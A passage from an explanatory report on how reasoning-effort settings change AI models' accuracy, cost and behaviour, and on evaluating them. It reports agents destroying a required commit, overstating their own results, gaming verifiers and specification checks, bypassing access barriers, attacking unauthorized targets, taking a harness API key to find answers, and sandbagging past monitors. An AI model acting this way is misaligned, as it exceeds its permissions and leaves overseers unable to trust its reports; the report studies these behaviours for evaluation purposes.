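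Needless revision is another possible cause. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The longest were less accurate, and they often contained repeated doubts and tests of every possible arrangement. But the length may not have caused the errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may write more to correct it. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, the results on these puzzles were more mixed.

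Mühlbacher suggests that something similar happens in web research, where models doubt good early findings and pursue sources that are less and less useful. Martin, writing about Claude, says that deliberation helps only while there is still evidence to find. Neither presents an experiment that isolates the cause. Both explanations fit the earlier finding in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) that longer reasoning didn't reliably help on questions that depend on knowledge.

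Revision can do direct damage when a model acts as an agent. In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository. Its lower-effort run passed, but its max-effort run rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep.

More reasoning can also make an agent less likely to notice problems outside its assigned task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* includes tasks in which agents have to notice a problem in a shared workspace that nobody has been assigned to fix. On 28 of these tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, concentrating on its assigned task and reading less of the workspace.

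Sometimes the model runs out of space in its context window, as Qwen 3.8 Max did on Argo-Bench, or reaches its output cap. The user can often fix this by shortening the material or raising the cap.

Longer reasoning may also make models overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can settle on a wrong answer early and then keep writing text that supports it. They tested this on 47 trick questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

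The paper's results don't support the theory well. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.104 with about 128 reasoning tokens to 0.050 with 512 and 0.015 with 2,048, so calibration was best with the most reasoning. But the paper also reports that average confidence exceeded average accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These figures can't both be correct, because calibration error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were valid.

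There is somewhat better evidence that more effort doesn't cure overconfidence. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) examined 140 runs by coding agents and found that the agents often reported better results than an independent evaluation did. On one metric, this happened in 83% of Claude Code's runs and about half of those by OpenAI's Codex, with no sign of improvement at higher effort. The agents checked their work in different ways, so the comparison between them is only descriptive. The results still suggest that users shouldn't rely on an agent's own report to decide whether it needs more effort.

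### Choosing an effort level

The simplest policy is to use one effort level for everything, ideally after testing several on the user's own tasks. Martin suggests that if scores stay flat as effort rises on a test that still has room for improvement, the task doesn't need more thinking. When Anthropic reduced Claude Opus 5.5's effort to low on LegalBench, a set of legal questions, thinking tokens fell by about 84% and accuracy changed by less than a point. Total cost fell by 67%, partly because of caching and cheaper batch processing.

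A fixed level will still be too high for some tasks and too low for others, so Sun and colleagues tried letting the models choose. They showed each model the task description and asked for the lowest level at which it could still solve the task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. The description may not contain enough information, since a fault that takes one line to describe can take hours to find. The models also chose while running at their lowest reasoning level, and might have chosen better with more reasoning.

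A third policy waits for evidence. The user runs the task at the lowest reasoning level, checks the result, and retries at the highest level only if the check fails. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. Its average cost is:

cost = cost at low + (1 − p) × cost at the highest level

The policy is cheaper than always using the highest level if p, the chance that low effort succeeds, is greater than the cost of a low-effort run divided by the cost of a run at the highest level. For example, if low effort costs a quarter as much, it has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. The real threshold is usually higher because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be hard ones, on which a high-effort run costs more than average.

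Compared with always using the highest level, laddering reduced the median cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on a version of SWE-Bench Pro without access to existing fixes. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, and Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%. But laddering increased costs for four of the eight models on Terminal-Bench, including by 88.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

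Laddering succeeded at least as often as the highest level for every model and benchmark, but the scoring method guaranteed this. Sun and colleagues combined existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run succeeded, so laddering couldn't score lower than the high-effort run alone. For a fairer comparison, they used the DeepSWE runs to give every policy up to two attempts. The table shows each policy's success rate and average cost per task when a failed first attempt is retried once.

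| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

The highest level was xhigh for the first four models and max for GLM-5.2, whose lowest reasoning level is high. Two attempts at the highest level solved the most tasks for every model. For Sol, that added 3.1 points over laddering but cost 59% more, so laddering is the better choice unless those last few successes are valuable. Luna almost never solved these tasks at low effort, and starting at the highest level added 13.5 points.

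Counting the user's waiting time can also change the comparison. When Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, the saving from laddering on Terminal-Bench rose from 4.8% to 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and fell from 30.5% to 19.6% for Kimi K3. This valuation assumes that the user does nothing else while the model generates text, which is often untrue for long agent tasks.

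Laddering depends most on how accurately the first attempt is checked. The benchmarks came with correct answers or tests, so Sun and colleagues could reliably tell whether that attempt had succeeded. Suppose low effort solves 60% of tasks and a high-effort retry solves half of the rest. With a perfect check, laddering solves 80%. If the check accepts half of the wrong results, only 20% of tasks get a retry, and the success rate falls to 70%. A user who could get 75% by always using high effort would then do worse with laddering.

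Programmers with thorough tests can check an answer almost perfectly, but someone asking for legal research or a business forecast usually can't, and may not learn that the first answer was wrong until much later. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt can start fresh, which isn't possible if the first one has already sent an email or changed a live database.

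## Does the setting change what a model can do or what it tries to do?

Retrying a failed task at a higher effort level makes sense only if low effort caused the failure. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) suggests asking, "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?" It recommends raising the effort in the first case and using a larger model in the second.

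Evaluators similarly distinguish a model's ability, which is what it achieves with given resources when it tries, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do, including how much it tries. The resources include tokens, tools, time and the information in the prompt, and a statement about ability is incomplete unless it specifies them. A model might be able to repair a program with 50,000 tokens and a way to run tests, but not with 2,000 tokens and no tools.

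An effort level changes what a model tries to do, which in turn limits what it can do on that request. The level changes how soon the model tends to stop, but doesn't take away tokens or tools. Anthropic says it affects how thorough and certain Claude needs to be before it considers a task done. A model that stops sooner does less computation, and some problems can't be solved without a long sequence of steps.

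A score at low effort combines the two. If short attempts never succeed by luck, then:

success rate = t × a

Here t is the share of runs in which the model makes a full attempt, and a is the share of full attempts that succeed. A model that makes a full attempt in 40% of runs and succeeds in 75% of those attempts scores 30%, the same as a model that always makes a full attempt and succeeds 30% of the time. Getting the first model to make a full attempt in every run could raise its score to 75%, but the second model already does this, so its score would not change.

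### Why a low-effort run might fail

A failure at low effort has three main explanations, apart from bad luck. Each predicts a different result when the evaluator changes the conditions.

| Explanation | What the failed run looks like | What a test would find |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation allowed | A token, time or cost limit ends the work partway | The model succeeds at the same effort level once the limit is higher |
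| A learned habit of stopping early | The model ends the run itself, with files unread or tests not run | The model succeeds at low effort when a prompt asks for care or the software makes it continue |
| No working method at any effort | The model uses the relevant information and still gets the answer wrong | The model fails repeatedly at every effort level |

Too little computation is clearly distinguishable from stopping early only when an outside limit ended the run. With an effort level and a generous output cap, the model's own output determines when the run ends, so a shortage of computation usually results from the model's tendency to stop early. Training can create that tendency, because a reward that penalizes token use can be higher for giving up on a hard problem than for continuing.

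The easiest test is an **effort sweep**, which runs the same task at different effort levels. If the model fails at low effort and reliably succeeds at high effort, it has a working method. But the sweep doesn't show whether the extra computation or the greater persistence made the difference, because a higher level increases both.

Failure at every effort level is harder to interpret. Testing each level on Argo-Bench's ambiguous question about refused orders would have suggested that no model could do the task, but more than a third of runs passed once the researchers clarified the question.

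**Repeated attempts** help to rule out bad luck. If a model fails n times in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its chance of success on one attempt is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That gives an upper limit of 53% after four failures, 26% after ten and 10% after thirty. A handful of failures is therefore compatible with a fairly good chance of success, and no number of failures can bring the limit to zero.

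Repeated attempts are most useful when the model is also tested at different effort levels. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never succeeded in two attempts at low effort, but it solved more than half the tasks when the second attempt was at xhigh. Most of those low-effort failures therefore happened because Luna either stopped too soon or did too little computation in each attempt, not because it was unlucky or lacked the ability.

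Asking a model to think carefully directly tests whether its failures at low effort come from its habits rather than its abilities. Anthropic suggests that Claude Opus 4.7 users who have to keep effort low for fast replies add a sentence saying that the task involves multi-step reasoning and asking the model to think carefully. If the model then succeeds, it had the necessary knowledge and skill at low effort but wasn't using them. If it still fails, the result is less informative because the model may have ignored the request.

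Forced continuation tests whether the model failed because it decided to stop. On an open-weight model, the evaluator can use budget forcing to prolong the reasoning. Users of GPT, Claude and Gemini models can't edit the hidden reasoning, so the nearest substitute is a harness that asks the model to check its finished answer and continue.

If the harness sends a request to continue only after wrong answers, the model can infer that it made a mistake. The harness should send the same request after right answers too, and the evaluator should count how many of those the model changes to wrong ones.

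For everyday use, Anthropic recommends looking at the failed run. It suggests higher effort if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a job partway through, and a larger model if Claude had all the relevant context and clearly tried. It advises users to check whether the prompt was too vague or Claude lacked the right tools before changing either setting. Anthropic also reports that, in its tests, Claude Fable 5 finished some long jobs that the Opus and Sonnet models couldn't finish at any effort level. It doesn't describe the jobs or say how often it repeated them, but the result is what one would expect if the Opus and Sonnet models had no working method for those jobs.

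### Higher effort changes how agents work

The clearest evidence that effort changes how a model behaves comes from Sun and colleagues, who examined what agents did in their runs as well as whether they succeeded. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can contain the reference fix, the repair that the human developers eventually made. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of the 44 tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh effort.

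Reading an old change takes only a command or two, so Sol could have done it at low effort too. The difference is therefore mainly in what Sol tends to do. Longer runs give an agent more chances to find the fix, but that probably explains only part of the rise. On tasks that Sol solved at every level, it made about 1.9 times as many model calls at xhigh as at low. If each call had the same chance of leading to the fix, the extra calls would have raised the rate from 15.9% to about 28%.

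A programmer repairing real software might reasonably look through its history, so this isn't necessarily cheating. But it makes the score misleading for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can write the repair itself. Sun and colleagues therefore made a corrected version of the test without the old history and restricted internet access to approved sources of software packages. Sol still tried to look up an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked those attempts.

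The correction lowered all eight models' scores at their highest effort level by 11.4 to 29.5 points. It also made higher effort look much less useful. The table gives the change in score from each model's lowest reasoning level to its highest.

| Model | Change in the original version | Change in the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +45.5 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +15.9 | +11.4 |
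| GPT-5.6 Sol | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +25.0 | +18.2 |

The average gain fell from about 26 points to 8. With 44 tasks and one run per level, a difference of three or four tasks can easily be chance, so the individual figures are rough. The correction may also have removed information that an agent could legitimately use, such as the reasons for earlier changes to the code. Still, the gain shrank for every model. The simplest explanation is that much of the benefit of higher effort on the original test came from finding existing answers, so a change in the models' behavior would have looked like a gain in ability on a performance curve from that test.

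Higher effort also led to more checking. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs, then counted how often an agent planned a check, ran one or confirmed that a result was as expected. On the corrected software tasks, all eight models checked more at their highest effort level than at their lowest. This was true of tasks they passed at both levels and of tasks they failed at both.

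On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both effort levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Most of the additional checking went into work that was already good enough to pass. Some of it may still have been worthwhile, because an agent doesn't know which of its results are correct before checking them.

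An agent can also check the wrong thing. In its run at the highest effort level on a task called dna-insert, Sol reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the test's own check of that requirement. Sol's low-effort run passed.

According to Anthropic, Claude at lower effort is also more likely to ask the user for missing context than to use tokens working it out. An automated test can easily count such a request as a failure. If nobody is there to answer, the question ends the run or wastes a turn, even though a user might have answered it in a few words.

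Anthropic also says that Claude generally doesn't inflate its token use on simple tasks at higher effort. Sun and colleagues found that higher effort generally cost more even on tasks that a model solved at every level, which fits poorly with Anthropic's claim unless many of those tasks weren't simple in Anthropic's sense.

### Shortcuts and rule-breaking

Higher effort makes some models more likely to exploit a badly designed test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can avoid finding a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tests only whether each train has the right label will accept the list.

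To catch this, Helff and colleagues ran each answer again on the same trains with new names. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5-mini gave no such shortcut answers at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. At high effort, 70% of them were on the hardest quarter of problems. In some of the shortcut answers, the list looked like a rule, which makes them harder for a human reader to spot.

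The shortcut is easier to write than a real rule, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain why it never appeared at low effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of its extra computation to find and exploit shortcuts. Alternatively, the model may give a wrong rule at low effort without detecting the error, while at high effort it finds that its rules don't work and resorts to a list. In either case, effort changes what the model does when it can't easily solve the problem.

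Training can create the tendency to use shortcuts. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the weak checker and one with the checker that renames the trains, and only the first learned to use shortcuts. The evidence on effort is narrower because it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found a weaker effect in a broader test, which used eight situations where a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format, so the model can score well by inventing an answer. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota by recording invalid sales.

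The effort comparison covered six models from 2025, and all six exploited these openings more often at high effort than at low. If effort made no difference, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because models from one developer tend to behave alike. The error bars for low and high effort overlapped for three of the six models, and the effect was strongest for OpenAI's models.

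The results also varied by situation. With more reasoning, the Claude models were less likely to record invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider either result plausible because more reasoning gives a model that cheats on impulse a chance to reconsider, but gives a model that cheats as part of a plan more opportunity to plan. The two Claude models' overall rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning, so a little reasoning may have been better for them than either none or a lot.

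Higher effort made one model behave better in a preliminary experiment reported in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which studies how models respond to a mandate to pursue profit. The mandate raised the rate of permissive decisions by OpenAI's o4-mini by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. The experiment used just ten trials for each combination of conditions. Three other models that had resisted the mandate in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level.

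*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) also found that effort had no measurable effect on a model's choices. Claude Opus 5 chose an option in each of 18 dilemmas, 40 times at each effort level. Raising the effort made it think more often, from never at the two lowest levels to about a fifth of the time at the highest. But because it thought so rarely even at the highest level, a large effect of thinking on its choices would have been hard to detect. If thinking changed the choice in a quarter of the cases where the model thought, only about 5% of the answers at that level would have been different.

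Effort can also change a model's strategy in a way that looks like a loss of ability. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports on a game in which one agent secretly plays an imposter who tries to kill the other players before they complete their missions. When GPT-5-mini played the imposter, raising its effort to high reduced its win rate from 58% to 21%. Its plans at high effort repeatedly postponed an attack until there would be no witnesses, which gave the other players time to finish. This excessive caution was a more direct cause of the drop than any loss of ability. The result comes from 24 matches with a single model as the imposter.

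Recent system cards, in which developers report their own safety tests, are long but contain limited evidence on effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of rule-breaking at maximum effort. In one test, when the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed an easier but unauthorized target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

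These figures show how much two models' conduct can differ at the same effort level, but not whether either model would break fewer rules at low effort. To find out, an evaluator would need to repeat the same tests at each level, as Helff and colleagues did with their puzzles.

### When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic inadvertently tested how users experience a lower effort level when it changed the default in Claude Code from high to medium. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February with high effort as the default, and some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks.

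Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog and then added a startup notice and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic changed the default back to high. It calls the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff" and says users told it they would rather have more intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

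Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change to medium effort as the default on Hacker News. He called medium the best compromise between intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and told those who wanted more thinking to set the effort to high. One user replied that they hadn't known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. The user said they had since set the effort to max and had no more bad sessions.

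Besides lower effort, Anthropic traced the complaints to two other faults in Claude Code that spring. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive until the bug was fixed on April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. The instruction lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

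Complaints made between March 4 and March 26 predate both later faults, so the change in default is the most likely explanation for any real decline in that period. But the change wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. Users who had seen the dialog may also have expected worse results.

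If most tasks are easy enough for medium effort, the average score drops only slightly, but the losses can still be serious for users with the hardest work. One of the most detailed complaints came from Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, who analyzed a large number of sessions. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Laurenzo found a shift from researching the code first to editing it straight away, which is the kind of change one would expect at lower effort.

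Laurenzo, however, blamed a different change, which hid Claude's thinking from users. Cherny replied that this affected only the display. In response to Laurenzo's estimate that the depth of thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, he pointed to the new default effort and the introduction of adaptive thinking on February 9. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the fall. The estimate may also be unreliable, since Cherny noted that the stored sessions no longer contained the thinking when it was hidden.

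A similar dispute arose in late 2023, when many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and was leaving tasks unfinished. OpenAI said it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the behavior wasn't intentional. In January 2024, it released a new version intended to reduce the problem. GPT-4 had no effort setting, so users couldn't rerun a task at a higher level to check whether the model could still finish it. Claude Code users could, and for many of them changing that setting was enough to fix the problem.

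### What an effort sweep can and can't establish

An effort sweep is a cleaner comparison than most because the weights, tasks and harness stay the same while the effort setting changes. Scores from two models can differ for many reasons, including size and training data. If a model reliably solves a task at high effort that it failed at low effort, it must already have had the necessary knowledge and skill when it failed.

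Comparing effort levels is a less reliable way to measure the effect of computation alone, because a higher level leads not only to longer reasoning but also to more searching, more checking and sometimes more shortcuts. An evaluator who wants to know what the extra tokens contribute needs to control for these other behaviors separately, as Sun and colleagues did by removing the reference fixes. The evaluator can also cut off an open-weight model's reasoning at different lengths, which keeps the instruction the same each time.

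A model's score at the top setting also isn't a proven upper limit on its ability. Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) originally gave the level as max, but Anthropic corrected it two days after publication. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 solved 80.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73.0% at max, though that difference could be due to chance. Even when the top level scores highest of those tested, a better prompt, a different harness or more attempts could raise the score further.

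Sandbagging is a more serious problem because a model could do it at any effort level. A model that stops early at low effort is following the user's setting, so its poor result isn't sandbagging.

Suppose a model could score 30% at low effort, 45% at medium and 60% at high, but deliberately gives wrong answers to a third of the questions it could get right. Its scores would be 20%, 30% and 40%. Because they still rise with effort, the curve wouldn't show that the model was deliberately answering wrong. The model could also hold its score at 20% at every level, which would look the same as having no working method for the other 80% of the questions.

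OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it performed poorly on purpose or lacked the ability to do better. The model's written reasoning can help, because the model may reveal there that it plans to underperform. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on purpose, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. In another evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately little.

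Low effort makes this kind of monitoring harder because it leaves less reasoning to read. Astra can also do considerably more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, so a short chain of thought is weaker evidence that the model did little work. OpenAI's findings show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it does by default, so they aren't evidence that its ordinary low-effort failures are deliberate.

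Higher effort may bring a different problem, because a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to work out that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max. Part of the increase may be because longer reasoning leaves more room to mention a suspicion, rather than because the model was suspicious more often. Still, if a model deliberately underperformed only when it recognized a test, raising the effort could make this sandbagging more frequent.

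A stronger test is to train the model further on correct solutions to similar tasks. If its score jumps after a small amount of training, the model probably had most of the ability already and wasn't using it. With more training, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it. Outside evaluators who can use a model only through its developer's service usually can't train it this way, but anyone with an account can test it at different effort settings.

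## Can one score state the capability of a model with an effort setting?

A claim such as "the model scores 60%" leaves out most of what determined the score. On a given test, the score depends on at least five things:

score = S(model, effort level, total token budget, harness, number of attempts)

When a claim about a score names only the model, readers have to guess the test settings. A model with five effort levels can have 80 different scores on one test if evaluators use four token budgets, two harnesses, and either one or five attempts per task.

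The number of attempts can matter as much as the effort level. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. If the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, write the dependence on computation as a curve:

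G(B) = average of U(B) over tasks and runs

Here B is the budget, and U(B) is the value of the answer that the system returns within it, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. U(B) need not rise as B increases. Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat the whole system as the object being tested, including the model's weights, the prompt, the stopping rule and any software that chooses among several answers.

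A ranking of two models on a test is also incomplete without the effort setting, unless one model scores higher at every setting a user might choose. If their score curves cross, each model is better at some settings.

### A ranking that depends on effort

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) reports a test done for the Ruby on Rails project, which maintains a framework for building web applications. Coding agents had three attempts at adding each of 20 features to an application called Fizzy. The researchers ran the models at their default effort and then at the highest level available. The table gives the total cost of the 60 runs and the share that succeeded.

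| Model | Default effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium: 35%, $150 | max: 53%, $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high: 32%, $548 | max: 32%, $1,146 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium: 28%, $175 | high: 23%, $191 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high: 25%, $591 | max: 32%, $902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium: 18%, $45 | max: 28%, $221 |
| Grok 4.6 | high: 15%, $254 | xhigh: 17%, $395 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | high: 12%, $23 | max: 17%, $33 |
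| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium: 10%, $158 | max: 20%, $782 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium: 0%, $1.69 | max: 27%, $29 |

At default effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash came third of the 11 models tested and GPT-5.6 Luna came last, with no successes. At the highest effort, Luna came fifth and Gemini sixth, and Luna did about as well as Gemini for less than a sixth of the cost. Someone who saw only the default scores would conclude that Luna couldn't do this kind of work.

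Luna took 19 steps and three minutes per run at medium effort, and 90 steps and 19 minutes at max. It ran the application's tests five times as often at max as at medium, where, according to Kryukov and colleagues, it guessed.

With only 20 tasks, the evidence is much stronger for Luna's improvement than for its lead over Gemini. Luna's rise from 0 to 16 successful runs is too large to be due to chance, but its lead at the highest effort was only 16 runs to 14. Because the three attempts at a task tend to have the same result, 60 runs provide less information than 60 separate tasks would. Gemini's drop was also small. It lost three runs, all on tasks it had solved in only two of three attempts at medium effort.

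The harness changed one model's result more than effort did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash originally succeeded in 37% of its runs at max effort, which would have put it in second place. Kryukov and colleagues then found that in 22 of the 60 runs, it had taken the API key the harness used to call it and used the key to have another model with web search look for Fizzy's source code. After they blocked access to the key and repeated the test, its score was 17%.

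They also found that the harness restored the application's old tests before grading, so an agent that correctly changed a test along with a feature could score zero for finished work. They regraded every run.

### Larger token budgets at a fixed effort level

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a UK AISI study, varied the total token budget and the number of attempts instead of the effort level. The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. The study also included earlier UK AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

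In the main experiment, the researchers kept every model at a high effort setting and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Their results therefore show what happens when a model works for longer at one effort level, not what happens when a user raises the level.

Each run had a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting input, output and reasoning. When the conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, but the run ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

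In one version of the main experiment, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, or a partial score on the medical test. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Each model attempted each task five times in each version. The table compares the study's token limit with the usual limit in published tests, or with the highest where published limits vary.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain | Models still improving at the limit |
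|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
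| Short hacking tasks | 71 | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (a simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the token limit, it was rising by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, HealthBench scores flattened within the usual limit for every model, so the budget hardly affects them. On the hacking tasks, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens.

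The average gain on Terminal-Bench is small partly because it covers only a 37% increase in tokens, from 7.3 million to 10 million. If scores kept rising at the same rate on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in tokens would add about 9 points, not much less than on FrontierMath. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

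The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. All the results come from a single, deliberately simple harness. With a better harness, a curve that looks flat might keep rising.

### Why a fixed budget hides more of a newer model's ability

McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. For tasks within reach, reliability was the share of runs in which the model solved the task, and efficiency was the number of output tokens it needed to do so.

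Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were more reliable on five of the six. They were also more efficient on four, using fewer tokens, but efficiency showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Much of the improvement in newer models is on harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. A small budget lowers a newer model's score more than an older model's, because it stops the newer model before it finishes those tasks, while the older model would have failed them anyway. A small budget would be enough to show the improvement if newer models mainly solved the same tasks with fewer tokens.

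UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One task, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon on its hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

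### How the score counts attempts

Allowing more than one answer improved scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first answer to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the harness showed the model which answers were wrong, but 9.3 when it didn't.

These scores are higher than most users could expect, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. A run passed even if the model later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

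A correct answer keeps its credit however long the model continues, so this scoring rule also prevents the curves from ever going down. They can show where extra tokens stop helping, but they can't show extra tokens lowering the score. An effort sweep can, because each level is a separate run with its own final answer.

Even with a fixed total of tokens, the score can depend on how the evaluator divides them. At the full budget, ten shorter runs solved 60.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, while one long run solved 41.7%. A question counted as solved if any of the ten runs was correct, so a user would need a way to pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath, the advantage was only 2.8 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

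METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, makes a related distinction between curves drawn from a single long run, with the score recorded as token use grows, and curves drawn from separate runs with different budgets. The two match only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. A person with a day to finish a job plans differently from one with a week, and an effort level similarly affects a model's approach from the first step. So the curves from the UK AISI study can't substitute for an effort sweep, even over the same range of tokens.

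### Why "high" doesn't mean the same thing everywhere

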